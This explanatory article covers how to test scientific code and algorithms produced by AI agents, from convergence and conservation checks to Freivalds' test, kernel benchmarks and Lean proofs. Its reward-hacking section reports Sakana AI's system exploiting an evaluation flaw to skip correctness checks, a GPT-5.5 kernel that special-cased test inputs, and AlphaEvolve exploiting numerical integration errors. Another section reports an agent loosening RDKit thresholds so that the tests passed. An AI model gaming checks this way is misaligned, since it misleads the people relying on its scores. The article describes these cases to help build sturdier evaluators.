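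OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had one of the lower failure rates on the convergence test, 8.6 percent, but achieved it by defaulting to simple first-order methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 wrote many more higher-order programs and still failed fairly rarely. On the equations for compressible gas flow, the failure rate averaged 60.5 percent across models. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The results still show why a benchmark should report the method's order alongside the failure rate, because otherwise a model can improve its score by always choosing the crudest method that works.

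In *CodePDE*, the reference program for advection, in which a pattern moves without changing shape, used the exact formula but had a relative error of 1.03 × 10⁻³ against the stored solutions. Many of the generated programs had a smaller error, 9.74 × 10⁻⁴, and the best had an error of 8.24 × 10⁻⁴. A numerical method cannot be more accurate than the exact solution, so differences this small presumably come from the stored data or from how the reference program evaluated the formula on a grid. Comparing a program with itself on finer grids avoids this problem.

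Manufactured solutions would also have avoided this problem, but they need a source term, and the required function header in *CodePDE*'s published example has no argument for one. The solver in that example, for Burgers' equation (a simple model of fluid flow), takes only a starting state, a list of times and a viscosity. A designer who wants to use manufactured solutions has to include the source term in the header from the start.

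### Conservation laws and other physical constraints

To test whether code obeys a conservation law, the tester compares the total of the conserved quantity, such as mass or electric charge, at the start of a simulation with the total at later times. This catches material leaking through a boundary, or a flow that one cell loses but its neighbor does not gain. It misses errors that move the right amount to the wrong place, and a program in which nothing ever moves would also pass.

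Correct programs can fail such a test because the numerical method may violate a law that holds for the exact equation. Euler's method, the simplest way to step an equation forward in time, multiplies the energy of a frictionless spring by 1 + h² at every step of size h, in suitable units. After 1,000 steps of 0.01, the energy has grown by 10.5 percent. After 10,000 steps of 0.001, which cover the same time, it has grown by 1.0 percent. A test for exact energy conservation would reject both runs. A better test checks that the gain shrinks at the rate expected for the method as the step size decreases, and requires exact conservation only when the method guarantees it.

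A result must also not depend on settings that have no physical meaning. OpenMM, a package for simulating molecules, calculates electric energy by splitting a long sum into two parts, with a parameter α controlling the split. The total should be the same for every α. In one *AInsteinBench* task, this calculation lacked a term that matters only when the simulated system has a net electric charge. The agent put a single charged particle in a box and calculated its energy with α = 3 and α = 4. The results differed by about 1.3 kilojoules per mole. After the agent added the term, the difference fell to about 0.001. With a finer grid and stricter error settings, it fell to about 0.00002, which shows that the remaining difference was numerical error and not another missing term.

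OpenMM's original tests did not include this check. *AInsteinBench* does not add such physical checks to every task. It grades its 244 tasks mainly with the scientific packages' own tests and reference data, which its reviewers checked and sometimes revised. Two of its case studies show how such tests can fail to check the physics that matters.

One case involved RDKit, a chemistry package that should refuse to build a three-dimensional model of a geometrically impossible molecule but was also refusing some possible ones. The agent lowered two thresholds for all molecules, one of them from 0.50 to 0.20, so the program accepted the possible molecules but also some impossible ones. The change passed because the tests contained no impossible molecules. A test of a physical constraint needs inputs that violate the constraint, to check whether the program rejects them.

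The other was a false rejection. PySCF, a quantum chemistry package, finds the energy of an atom by repeating a calculation until the result settles. An agent fixed a case that had failed to settle, and its energy agreed with the reference to at least nine decimal places. The test rejected the fix because it took about 16 rounds and the limit was 9. The bug report required convergence to the right energy but set no limit on rounds.

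### Metamorphic relations

The α test compares two runs without needing the correct energy for either, so it tests a *metamorphic relation*, a rule connecting the outputs for related inputs. The tester runs the program on one input, changes the input as the relation prescribes, runs the program again and compares the outputs. Nobody has to work out an expected value, so a computer can repeat the test on thousands of inputs.

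A standard example is sin(π − x) = sin x. A program for the sine function must give the same result for 1.234 and π − 1.234, up to rounding. But a program that always returns zero also satisfies this relation, since 0 = 0. So does every function whose graph is symmetric about π/2. Adding more relations removes some of the wrong programs:

| The program returns | sin(π − x) = sin x | sin(−x) = −sin x | sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 | sin(π/6) = 1/2 |
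|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 1/2 | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| 2 sin x | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| sin 3x | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| sin 5x | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The last column is an ordinary test with a known value, and it is the only one that rejects sin 3x. All four tests together still accept sin 5x. Adding a second known value, sin(π/4) ≈ 0.707, rejects that program, which returns −0.707. Combining relations is most useful when they constrain different things, such as symmetry, size and scale, because ten variations on the same symmetry would still accept the program that returns zero.

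Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*, measured how much the choice of relation matters. They planted scientific faults, such as broken conservation, in 12 small programs. On a scale where 1 means detecting every planted fault, relations aimed at the type of fault in question scored only 0.275 on average, and other relations only 0.061. The difference was smaller than the large effect they had set in advance as their threshold. Each program was under two kilobytes and returned a single number, so the figures may not carry over to large simulations.

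Finding valid relations takes knowledge of the subject. In some fields, theory provides them. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes optimization, the search for the best choice under constraints, as a rare field with an unlimited supply of provable relations. For instance, removing a constraint can never make the cheapest plan more expensive. Elsewhere, people guess the relations or extract them from existing code, and some are false.

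Language models can now do some of this work. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies. The one most relevant to scientific code used a program for thermal-hydraulic safety design, which deals with heat and fluid flow. The researchers had a model propose metamorphic relations and check them, then revised them with feedback from experts. The method found all 44 relations that experts had identified, plus 24 more. These counts leave out any invalid relations the experts had to reject. When other researchers asked ChatGPT for relations for nine systems, a large portion of the proposals were vague, unjustifiable or incorrect.

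A study of property-based testing gives a better idea of how common false alarms are. In this related technique, the tester states a property and a program searches for inputs that violate it. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent read 100 Python packages, propose properties, test them and report violations. They reviewed 50 of the reports and found that 56 percent described real bugs. One false alarm involved a function for the date of Easter, which the agent expected always to return a Sunday. It didn't, but the maintainers said this was intended because the function can use different calendars.

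Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, ran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten programs. Only 9 of 30 sampled test failures were real bugs. Naziri and colleagues sampled raw failures, whereas Maaz and colleagues sampled reports the agent had already screened, so this result doesn't mean the agent had got worse. One of the nine bugs was in PyTorch, a machine learning library. Its function for Hermite polynomials, which appear in quantum mechanics and statistics, violated the documented formula that links each polynomial to the two before it.

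After a separate bug hunt and further screening, they sent 50 reports to the developers of PyTorch and JAX, a similar numerical library. The developers confirmed 36, of which 30 were new, and rejected one. Across all ten programs, 156 of the 180 reported bugs were wrong results, which tests that only check for crashes would have missed.

A benchmark designer can therefore use a model to suggest relations but should not let an unchecked relation affect a score. Testing each suggested relation on trusted programs helps. If a trusted program violates the relation, either the program has a bug or the relation is false, and the designer has to find out which before grading begins. A relation may be false even if trusted programs satisfy it, so an important relation still needs a derivation.

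### Comparing separately written programs

*Differential testing* means running independently written programs on the same inputs and looking for disagreement. It detects any fault that makes the outputs differ, including faults nobody has thought to write a property for.

The second program can be slow as long as it is easy to check. For 1,000 stars, for example, a tester can add up the gravitational forces between all 499,500 pairs with a few lines of code. Fast programs save time by treating distant groups of stars as single objects, so their results should differ from the full sum only by the error of that approximation. The slow version is practical only for small inputs, so it would not reveal a fault that appears with a million stars, such as a counter that overflows.

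Agreement between programs is convincing only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at two universities the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system, and the students wrote 27 programs without discussing the work. Each program used simulated radar data to calculate 241 true-or-false results, including whether to launch an interceptor. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

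Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. In the million tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Four of the programs made the same numerical error by comparing the cosines of angles when the task required comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs had to use a comparison function with limited precision, and angles of 0.001 and 0.002 radians have cosines that differ by only 0.0000015. More than one student also forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

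*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the shared failures partly to ambiguous specifications. Knight and Leveson, however, had revised their specification after an earlier experiment, and in their opinion ambiguity caused none of the common faults they found. They attributed the two described here to a lack of understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, which rewording the task would not fix.

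The experiment was limited to student programmers, one problem, and programs of no more than about 1,000 lines. It also counted two programs as failing together even if they got different results wrong, in which case comparing them would still reveal a disagreement. Some supporters of running several versions side by side criticized the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of describing it inaccurately.

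Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the original specification, 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more of these failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Even programs from different agent systems and in different languages shared failures, and many of the shared failures traced back to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

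Using several programs still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, whereas a majority vote among three failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. Agreement among separately written programs is therefore evidence of correctness, but weaker evidence than it would be if the programs failed independently. Programs by different authors or in different languages can still contain the same mistakes. A second program is more useful if it uses a different method, because that method may not have the same numerical weakness.

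### Programs that use random numbers

To test a program that draws random numbers, the tester has to examine many draws together. The basic method is to average N independent results and compare the average with a known value or another program's average. If single results have a standard deviation of σ, the average typically misses the true value by about its standard error, σ/√N. Testers commonly accept the program if the average is within three standard errors of the known value.

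Suppose a program estimates the area of a quarter circle with radius 1 by scattering random points over the unit square and counting the share that land inside. The true value is π/4, or about 0.785, and the standard deviation for a single point is 0.41. With 10,000 points the standard error is 0.0041, so a fault that shifts the result by 0.005 will usually pass. With a million points the standard error is 0.00041, and the same fault shifts the result by 12 standard errors. The tester should decide in advance how small an error the test must detect and choose the number of points accordingly.

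The standard error formula assumes independent draws. Many scientific simulations generate each state by changing the previous one slightly, so a thousand successive states may contain only as much information as a few dozen independent ones. The tester then has to estimate the standard error from separate runs or from averages over long blocks. Otherwise the test will reject correct programs too often.

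Even with independent draws, a correct program's result falls outside three standard errors about 0.27 percent of the time. In a benchmark with 100 such tests, a set of correct programs would therefore fail at least one test 24 percent of the time. Designers can widen the limit when there are many tests, or rerun a failed test with fresh random numbers and a larger N. If they rerun tests, they should count only the second result, so that wrong programs do not get a second try.

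An average can also be right when the distribution is wrong. A program that should produce values spread widely around 10 could return exactly 10 every time. Checking the variance catches that error. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test catches more kinds of error. For every value, it compares the share of draws at or below that value with the expected share, and it rejects the program if the largest gap is too big to be chance. The test ignores the order of the draws, so a program that returned the right values in increasing order would pass. The tester therefore also has to check whether successive draws are correlated.

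Some properties must hold for every draw, so testing them requires no statistics. The Wald distribution, which describes how long a randomly drifting particle takes to reach a barrier, never produces negative values. Maaz and colleagues studied an agent that tested NumPy's generator for this property and found negative draws. They occurred because the generator subtracted two nearly equal numbers, which left mostly rounding error. A test of the average could easily have missed the fault, because a few slightly negative values among many positive ones hardly change the average.

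## Checking the output of a newly discovered algorithm

When an agent discovers a new algorithm, the tester has no trusted program that uses the same method. The tester can often still check the answers, because many problems are easier to check than to solve. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a lot of trial division, but one multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The same check works whatever method produced the factors. The checker has to test the whole requirement, including that the factors are prime, because a checker that only multiplied would also accept 1 × 8,051.

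### Program checkers and Freivalds' test

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) defines what a program checker must do. Let P be a program meant to compute a function f. A *program checker* for f receives P and one input x, and it may also run P on other inputs. The checker must accept with high probability if P is correct on every input, and reject with high probability if P gives the wrong output for x. If P is right on x but wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject. *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers* (Mori and Itoh) describes the idea as an application of interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a stronger but untrusted prover.

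Blum and Kannan also required the checker's own work to grow more slowly with input size than the program's running time does. A checker that fast cannot simply solve the problem again, so it is less likely to repeat the program's mistakes.

In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a matrix product without recomputing it. Suppose a program returns C as the product of two n × n matrices A and B. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds' test picks a random vector r, each of whose entries is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes three matrix-vector multiplications, or about 3n² steps.

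Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the program returns 51 in place of 50, two of the four possible vectors expose the error:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fail |

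A wrong product C passes one trial with probability at most 1/2. It differs from AB in at least one entry, say in row i and column j. If every other entry of the random vector r is held fixed, switching the j-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr in row i by a nonzero amount, so that difference can be zero for at most one of the two values. The probability that a wrong product passes k independent trials is therefore at most 2⁻ᵏ. For n = 1,000, twenty trials take about 60 million steps, compared with a billion to multiply the matrices directly, and they miss a wrong product less than once in a million times and never reject a correct one.

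The tester must draw r after the program has returned C. If r were known in advance to be (1, 1), a program could add 1 to one entry of C and subtract 1 from its neighbor in the same row, and the test would still pass. The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic. With rounding, the tester needs a tolerance, and errors below it can go undetected in any number of trials. Whole-number matrices avoid rounding as long as every intermediate result stays below 2⁵³, because double precision exactly represents all whole numbers up to that size.

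### Checking the method as an algebraic identity

Freivalds' test checks one product. It does not show that the program will multiply the next pair of matrices correctly. Some methods are formulas, however, and a computer can check a formula for all inputs at once. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight:

| The seven products | The four entries of AB |
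|---|---|
| m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ |
| m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅ |
| m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄ |
| m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ |
| m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | |
| m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | |
| m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | |

The scheme computes c₁₂ as m₃ + m₅. When this sum is expanded, the terms −a₁₁b₂₂ and +a₁₁b₂₂ cancel and leave a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, as the definition of the matrix product requires. Each of the four entries can contain any of 16 products of an a with a b, so the full check compares 64 coefficients. If all 64 match, the scheme is correct for every pair of matrices.

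For 4 × 4 matrices, the same check has 4,096 coefficients. Applying Strassen's scheme twice, first to the blocks and then within them, takes 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve, an agent built by Google DeepMind, found a scheme that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, ran the agent on many matrix sizes, and it beat the best known count for 14 of them. Their evaluator rounded every coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer before checking a scheme, so that the accepted schemes were exact.

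The number of multiplications is a meaningful score only if the rules define which schemes count. An earlier DeepMind system found a scheme with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Novikov and colleagues note that other known methods need fewer than 49 multiplications but cannot be applied recursively to larger matrices. Such methods can rely on ab = ba, which holds for numbers but not for matrix blocks.

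Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* poses the next problem, which is to find a scheme that multiplies 4×4 matrices over the complex numbers using at most 47 multiplications. It requires each coefficient to be an exact fraction or a combination of fractions with a root of a stated polynomial. The checker rejects decimals, even 0.5.

The refusal has a mathematical reason. In 1979 Dario Bini and colleagues studied the product of two 2 × 2 matrices when one entry of the first, a₂₂, is zero. Every exact scheme for this partial product needs at least six multiplications, but they showed that five are enough to get as close as desired. One version of their scheme uses a small number ε:

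| The five products | The four entries of AB |
|---|---|
| p₁ = (a₁₂ + εa₁₁)(b₁₂ + εb₂₂) | c₁₁ = (p₂ − p₃ − p₄ + p₅)/ε |
| p₂ = (a₂₁ + εa₁₁)b₁₁ | c₁₂ ≈ (p₁ − p₃)/ε |
| p₃ = a₁₂b₁₂ | c₂₁ ≈ p₂ |
| p₄ = a₂₁(b₁₁ + b₁₂ + εb₂₁) | c₂₂ ≈ p₅ − p₃ |
| p₅ = (a₁₂ + a₂₁)(b₁₂ + εb₂₁) | |

Expanding the formula for c₁₂ gives a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂ + εa₁₁b₂₂, which is the correct value plus a small error. If ε is 10⁻⁶ and the other entries are all 1, the errors are one or two millionths, and the result passes NumPy's default tolerance. A benchmark that used this tolerance to check schemes would record five multiplications for a task that provably needs six. The exact check finds the leftover term εa₁₁b₂₂ and rejects the scheme. Approximate schemes are useful in their own right, and theorists have used them to derive faster exact methods for very large matrices, but benchmark reports need to state whether the schemes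 they count are exact or approximate.

### How discovery systems score candidates

In AlphaEvolve, the user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. Language models propose changes to the code, the evaluator scores each new version, and the better versions become starting points for further changes. Besides matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 percent of them and improved on it on about 20 percent.

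Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, extended this to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. The team mostly used a "search mode", in which each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it can. The evaluator scores the object, so an error in the search program doesn't matter if the object passes the check.

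One problem given to AlphaEvolve concerns difference bases. A difference basis for n is a set of whole numbers in which every number from 1 to n is the difference of two members. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} is a difference basis for n = 6. The score is the square of the set's size divided by n, here 16/6 or about 2.67, and lower is better. A checker only has to subtract whole numbers and see whether any number from 1 to n is missing from the differences. The previous record was 2.6571. AlphaEvolve could not beat it alone, but it reached 2.6390 after the researchers supplied code for a known family of sets.

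Other problems involve real numbers, so the evaluator needs a tolerance. The kissing number is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593. The evaluator added up the overlaps between spheres, and rounding often kept the total from reaching zero. Georgiev and colleagues accepted a total below about 10⁻²⁰ because a mathematical argument then guarantees that an exact arrangement exists. Bini's scheme has no such guarantee, since no exact scheme with five multiplications exists.

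Writing a good evaluator can take much longer than running it. Georgiev and colleagues report that setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve and found that they had spent many months working out which constraints and scores led it to valid solutions. The gap probably arises because a mathematical problem often comes with an exact definition of a valid answer, while applied scientists may discover a missing constraint only when a candidate violates it. Missing constraints may become a more common problem, since Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes uses from physics to electricity grids.

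Benchmarks for faster code have to measure running time as well as correctness. AlgoTune, a 2025 benchmark for speeding up numerical programs, gives each task its own solution check. For a system of equations Ax = b, for example, such a check can multiply A by the returned x and compare the result with b, so a new method does not have to follow the same steps as the old one.

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write faster GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors) for 250 machine learning workloads written in PyTorch. It counts a kernel as correct if its output matches PyTorch's on random inputs within a tolerance. The score, fastₚ, is the share of kernels that are correct and more than p times as fast as the PyTorch version.

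In this kind of benchmark, the tolerance also affects the speed, because a looser tolerance permits less precise arithmetic, which is faster. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes a version of the test with the tolerance tightened from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 10⁻³. Recent NVIDIA processors have a fast mode for matrix multiplication, TF32, that rounds each input by up to about 0.05 percent. A kernel that uses it may pass at 10⁻³ and fail at 10⁻⁴, so speedups measured under different tolerances are not directly comparable.

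Zhang and colleagues tested seven models in May 2026 and found that much of their apparent speedup came from how they were evaluated. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, wrote correct kernels that were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch under the standard protocol, but only 0.88 times as fast under the revised one. Most of the difference arose because the standard protocol ran PyTorch without TF32, which users can turn on with a single line of code. A kernel that did little more than use TF32 therefore looked like a discovery.

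The average covers only the problems a model solved, so readers also need the share it solved. On the 100 simplest problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 83 percent and averaged 0.84 on those, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 97 percent and averaged 0.28. Each model had only five independent attempts per problem and no feedback, so agents that can time and revise their kernels may do better. Newer benchmarks test agents directly. *D2K-Bench* (2026), for example, tests whether they can turn expert designs into efficient kernels.

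### When a high score comes from a weak checker

An agent that runs thousands of candidates through an evaluator tends to find the evaluator's mistakes, because a candidate that benefits from a mistake scores high and becomes the model for later candidates. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* defines it as improving a substitute measure without improving the real objective, or while harming it.

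The best-known case involves the Japanese company Sakana AI. In February 2025, its paper *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) reported kernels up to 381 times as fast as PyTorch. Outside analysts could not confirm the speedups. According to the company's statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that in some cases let it avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI had already discarded some results because the system had reused output from a previous PyTorch run. The company apologized, strengthened its evaluation code and promised to revise the paper.

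The paper also reported a median speedup of 1.34-fold over all 250 tasks, so the 381-fold result was an extreme outlier. Evaluators should read the code behind the largest speedups first.

Company researchers followed up with a new benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a revised system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Some tasks had outputs so small that numerical error could exceed them, and others had outputs that barely changed from one random input to the next. A kernel could pass such a task without doing the full calculation. Zhang and colleagues removed three tasks because their correct output was always zero, an extreme version of this flaw.

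The standard KernelBench test draws all inputs from between 0 and 1. One task is to compute ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that detected the shape of the test input and returned the input unchanged. This is correct for positive numbers, and the test recorded a 374-fold speedup. One such result can raise the geometric mean speedup over 100 problems by about 6 percent. Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that multiply the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The shortcut fails the −1 test because ReLU should return zero for negative inputs.

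Evaluators disagree about how much to vary the test inputs. Zhang and colleagues change the values but keep the shapes fixed, because programmers legitimately tune kernels for one input size. Lange and colleagues test several input configurations per task, because a kernel that handles only one size has little general use. Either rule is reasonable if the task description states which sizes the code must handle.

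**Exact or interval arithmetic.** The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried was to find a function f whose overlap with a shifted copy of itself is as large as possible at the worst shift. The evaluator computed the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve kept finding highly irregular functions for which integration errors produced impossibly high scores. A proof had already ruled out any score above 0.411, and an evaluator can use such a limit to flag false records.

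Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. The integral is then a simple sum that changes linearly as the copy shifts from one whole multiple of the step width to the next. The worst case therefore occurs at one of a finite number of shifts, and the evaluator can calculate the integral exactly at each one.

They also saw candidates exploit conditions that the evaluator checked only at separate points. Suppose a function must never be negative and the checker looks at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function (x − 0.05)² − 0.001 is positive at all of these points but equals −0.001 at x = 0.05. A finer grid would catch this example, but the next candidate could dip below zero between the new points.

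Interval arithmetic can check every point in an interval at once by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. If x lies between 0.04 and 0.06, then (x − 0.05)² lies between 0 and 0.0001, so the function lies between −0.001 and −0.0009 and is negative throughout that interval. The checker covers the whole domain with such intervals and accepts the function only if none of the calculated ranges goes below zero. With outward rounding, it never accepts a function that breaks the condition. It can reject a valid function when the calculated ranges are too wide, and the tester then splits the intervals further.

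To prevent a repeat of the Sakana AI case, the evaluator should run the candidate in a separate process with no access to the reference output or the grading code. The timer must also wait for the graphics processor to finish, because the command that starts a kernel can return before the calculation is complete. More runs reduce noise. *The FM Agent* describes an increase from 1 to 32 warm-up runs and from 10 to 128 timed runs. Lange and colleagues use several timing methods because launching a small kernel can take longer than running it.

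Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, written for AlphaEvolve users, recommends keeping the scoring code where the language model cannot see it, running each function twice on the same input to confirm that the outputs match, and being suspicious of any program that finishes within microseconds. It also recommends fixed random seeds, which are compatible with the need for fresh inputs if the two apply at different stages. Fixed inputs make scores comparable during the search, and users can then test the winning program on new inputs, as Google Cloud also advises.

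A language model can help screen candidates but is too unreliable to make the final decision on correctness. Lange and colleagues tuned three model-based verifiers to spot faulty kernels before running them, using sets of only 30 kernels. The verifiers' accuracy ranged from 73 percent for numerical errors to 82 percent for compilation errors. At that accuracy they can save processor time, but they would misjudge many kernels if used for scoring.

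### Untried inputs, optimality and running time

Even a perfect output checker verifies only the outputs it is run on. If the check takes little compute, users can keep running it after the evaluation. A program that multiplies matrices by a new method can apply Freivalds' test to every product and use the standard method to recompute any product that fails. The program may still contain faults, but it will rarely return a wrong product. The designer of a benchmark, however, has to base the score on a sample of inputs that the agent could not prepare for.

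Machine learning algorithms are harder to check, because no single output is the right one. DiscoBench, a system for generating algorithm-discovery tasks, has an agent develop a training algorithm on some datasets, then scores the models the algorithm produces on datasets the agent has never seen. For example, an algorithm developed on small images may be tested on a larger and more varied collection. A good score is evidence that the algorithm transfers to similar data, but it doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will work on any particular new dataset.

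A valid answer may also be far from the best one. The arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions proves that at least 593 fit, but the best known upper limit is 868. In another problem, Georgiev and colleagues looked for a function whose score was as close as possible to an upper limit of 1. The previous record was 0.88922, and AlphaEvolve raised it to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Two other mathematicians then reached 0.901564, and a longer AlphaEvolve run reached 0.961. Checking each value confirmed that it was a valid lower bound but didn't show how much it could be improved.

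For some problems, the agent can supply separate evidence that its answer is optimal. Suppose it plans how much water to send through each pipe in a network and delivers 7 units from the source to the destination. If it can also name a set of pipes with a total capacity of 7 whose removal would cut off the destination, no plan can deliver more. The plan and the set of pipes are both easy to check. Benchmark designers should require such evidence where it exists and otherwise describe the result as the best found so far.

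Timings, similarly, show only how a program performs on the inputs tested. Testers often estimate how running time grows by doubling the input size. If a program takes n² + n³/10⁶ steps, going from n = 1,000 to n = 2,000 multiplies the time by 4.004, which looks like quadratic growth. Beyond n = 1,000,000 the second term dominates, and each doubling comes closer to multiplying the time by eight. Running time can also depend on the order of the input. A simple version of quicksort is fast on shuffled lists but takes quadratic time on lists that are already sorted.

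Strassen's growth rate comes from a short proof rather than from timings, so it covers matrices far larger than anyone could time. His scheme reduces a multiplication of n × n matrices to seven multiplications of matrices half the size, and each of those to seven more at the next level down. When n is a power of 2, the total is therefore 7^(log₂ n), which equals n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81.

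## Proving an algorithm correct when no finite test can show it

Most claims that a program is correct on every input need a proof, as does the claim about Strassen's growth rate. The exceptions are claims about programs with few enough inputs to test them all, and about formulas that a computer can check directly, like the matrix multiplication schemes.

If a program fails on a share ε of inputs, the probability that k random tests all miss the fault is (1 − ε)ᵏ. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues (2026) calculate that 1,000 random tests will miss a fault affecting one input in 10,000 about 90 percent of the time. One of their examples is the binary search in Java's standard library, which found the midpoint between two positions by adding them and halving the sum. For very large arrays, the sum exceeded the largest number the program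 could store. Nobody noticed for nearly a decade, because no test used an array that large.

### A time bound that timings would contradict

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition has at most three parts joined by "or", such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". Trying every setting of n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. The best general method known in August 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page that tracks the record.

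In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c > 0, every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents one such algorithm. The o(n) in the title means that the exponent eventually falls below every fixed multiple of n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input.

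If a program reports that a formula is satisfiable and supplies a setting of the variables, the tester can easily check the answer by substituting the values into the formula. An answer of "unsatisfiable" means that every setting fails, and a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ settings, too many to try. The program can instead supply a certificate, a series of steps that ends in a contradiction. For example, a formula might require "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". The first two conditions together force x to be true, and the last two force it to be false, so no setting works. A simple checker can verify each step, although for some formulas the shortest certificate of this kind is exponentially long.

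Even if every answer is right, that does not establish the time bound. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives OpenAI's bound for n variables and m conditions as

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The fraction log log n / √log n tends to zero, which is enough to refute ETH, but it shrinks very slowly. Even if the hidden constant in the exponent were 1, the exponential part would not drop below 1.307ⁿ until n passed about 2⁵⁶⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

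Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out the threshold for the actual algorithm. The version that achieves the stated bound tries every setting unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. On any formula that fits in a computer, its running time would therefore double with each added variable. A tester who relied on timings would wrongly conclude that the algorithm takes exponential time.

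Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) compares what the two proofs cover. Anthropic's covers the main theorem of its paper, while OpenAI's covers a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. Both proofs count steps on a theoretical machine, but the papers give running times for a model closer to an ordinary computer. By November 6, Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, had reported checks that connect the two models for both proofs, though some of the connecting steps are in prose.

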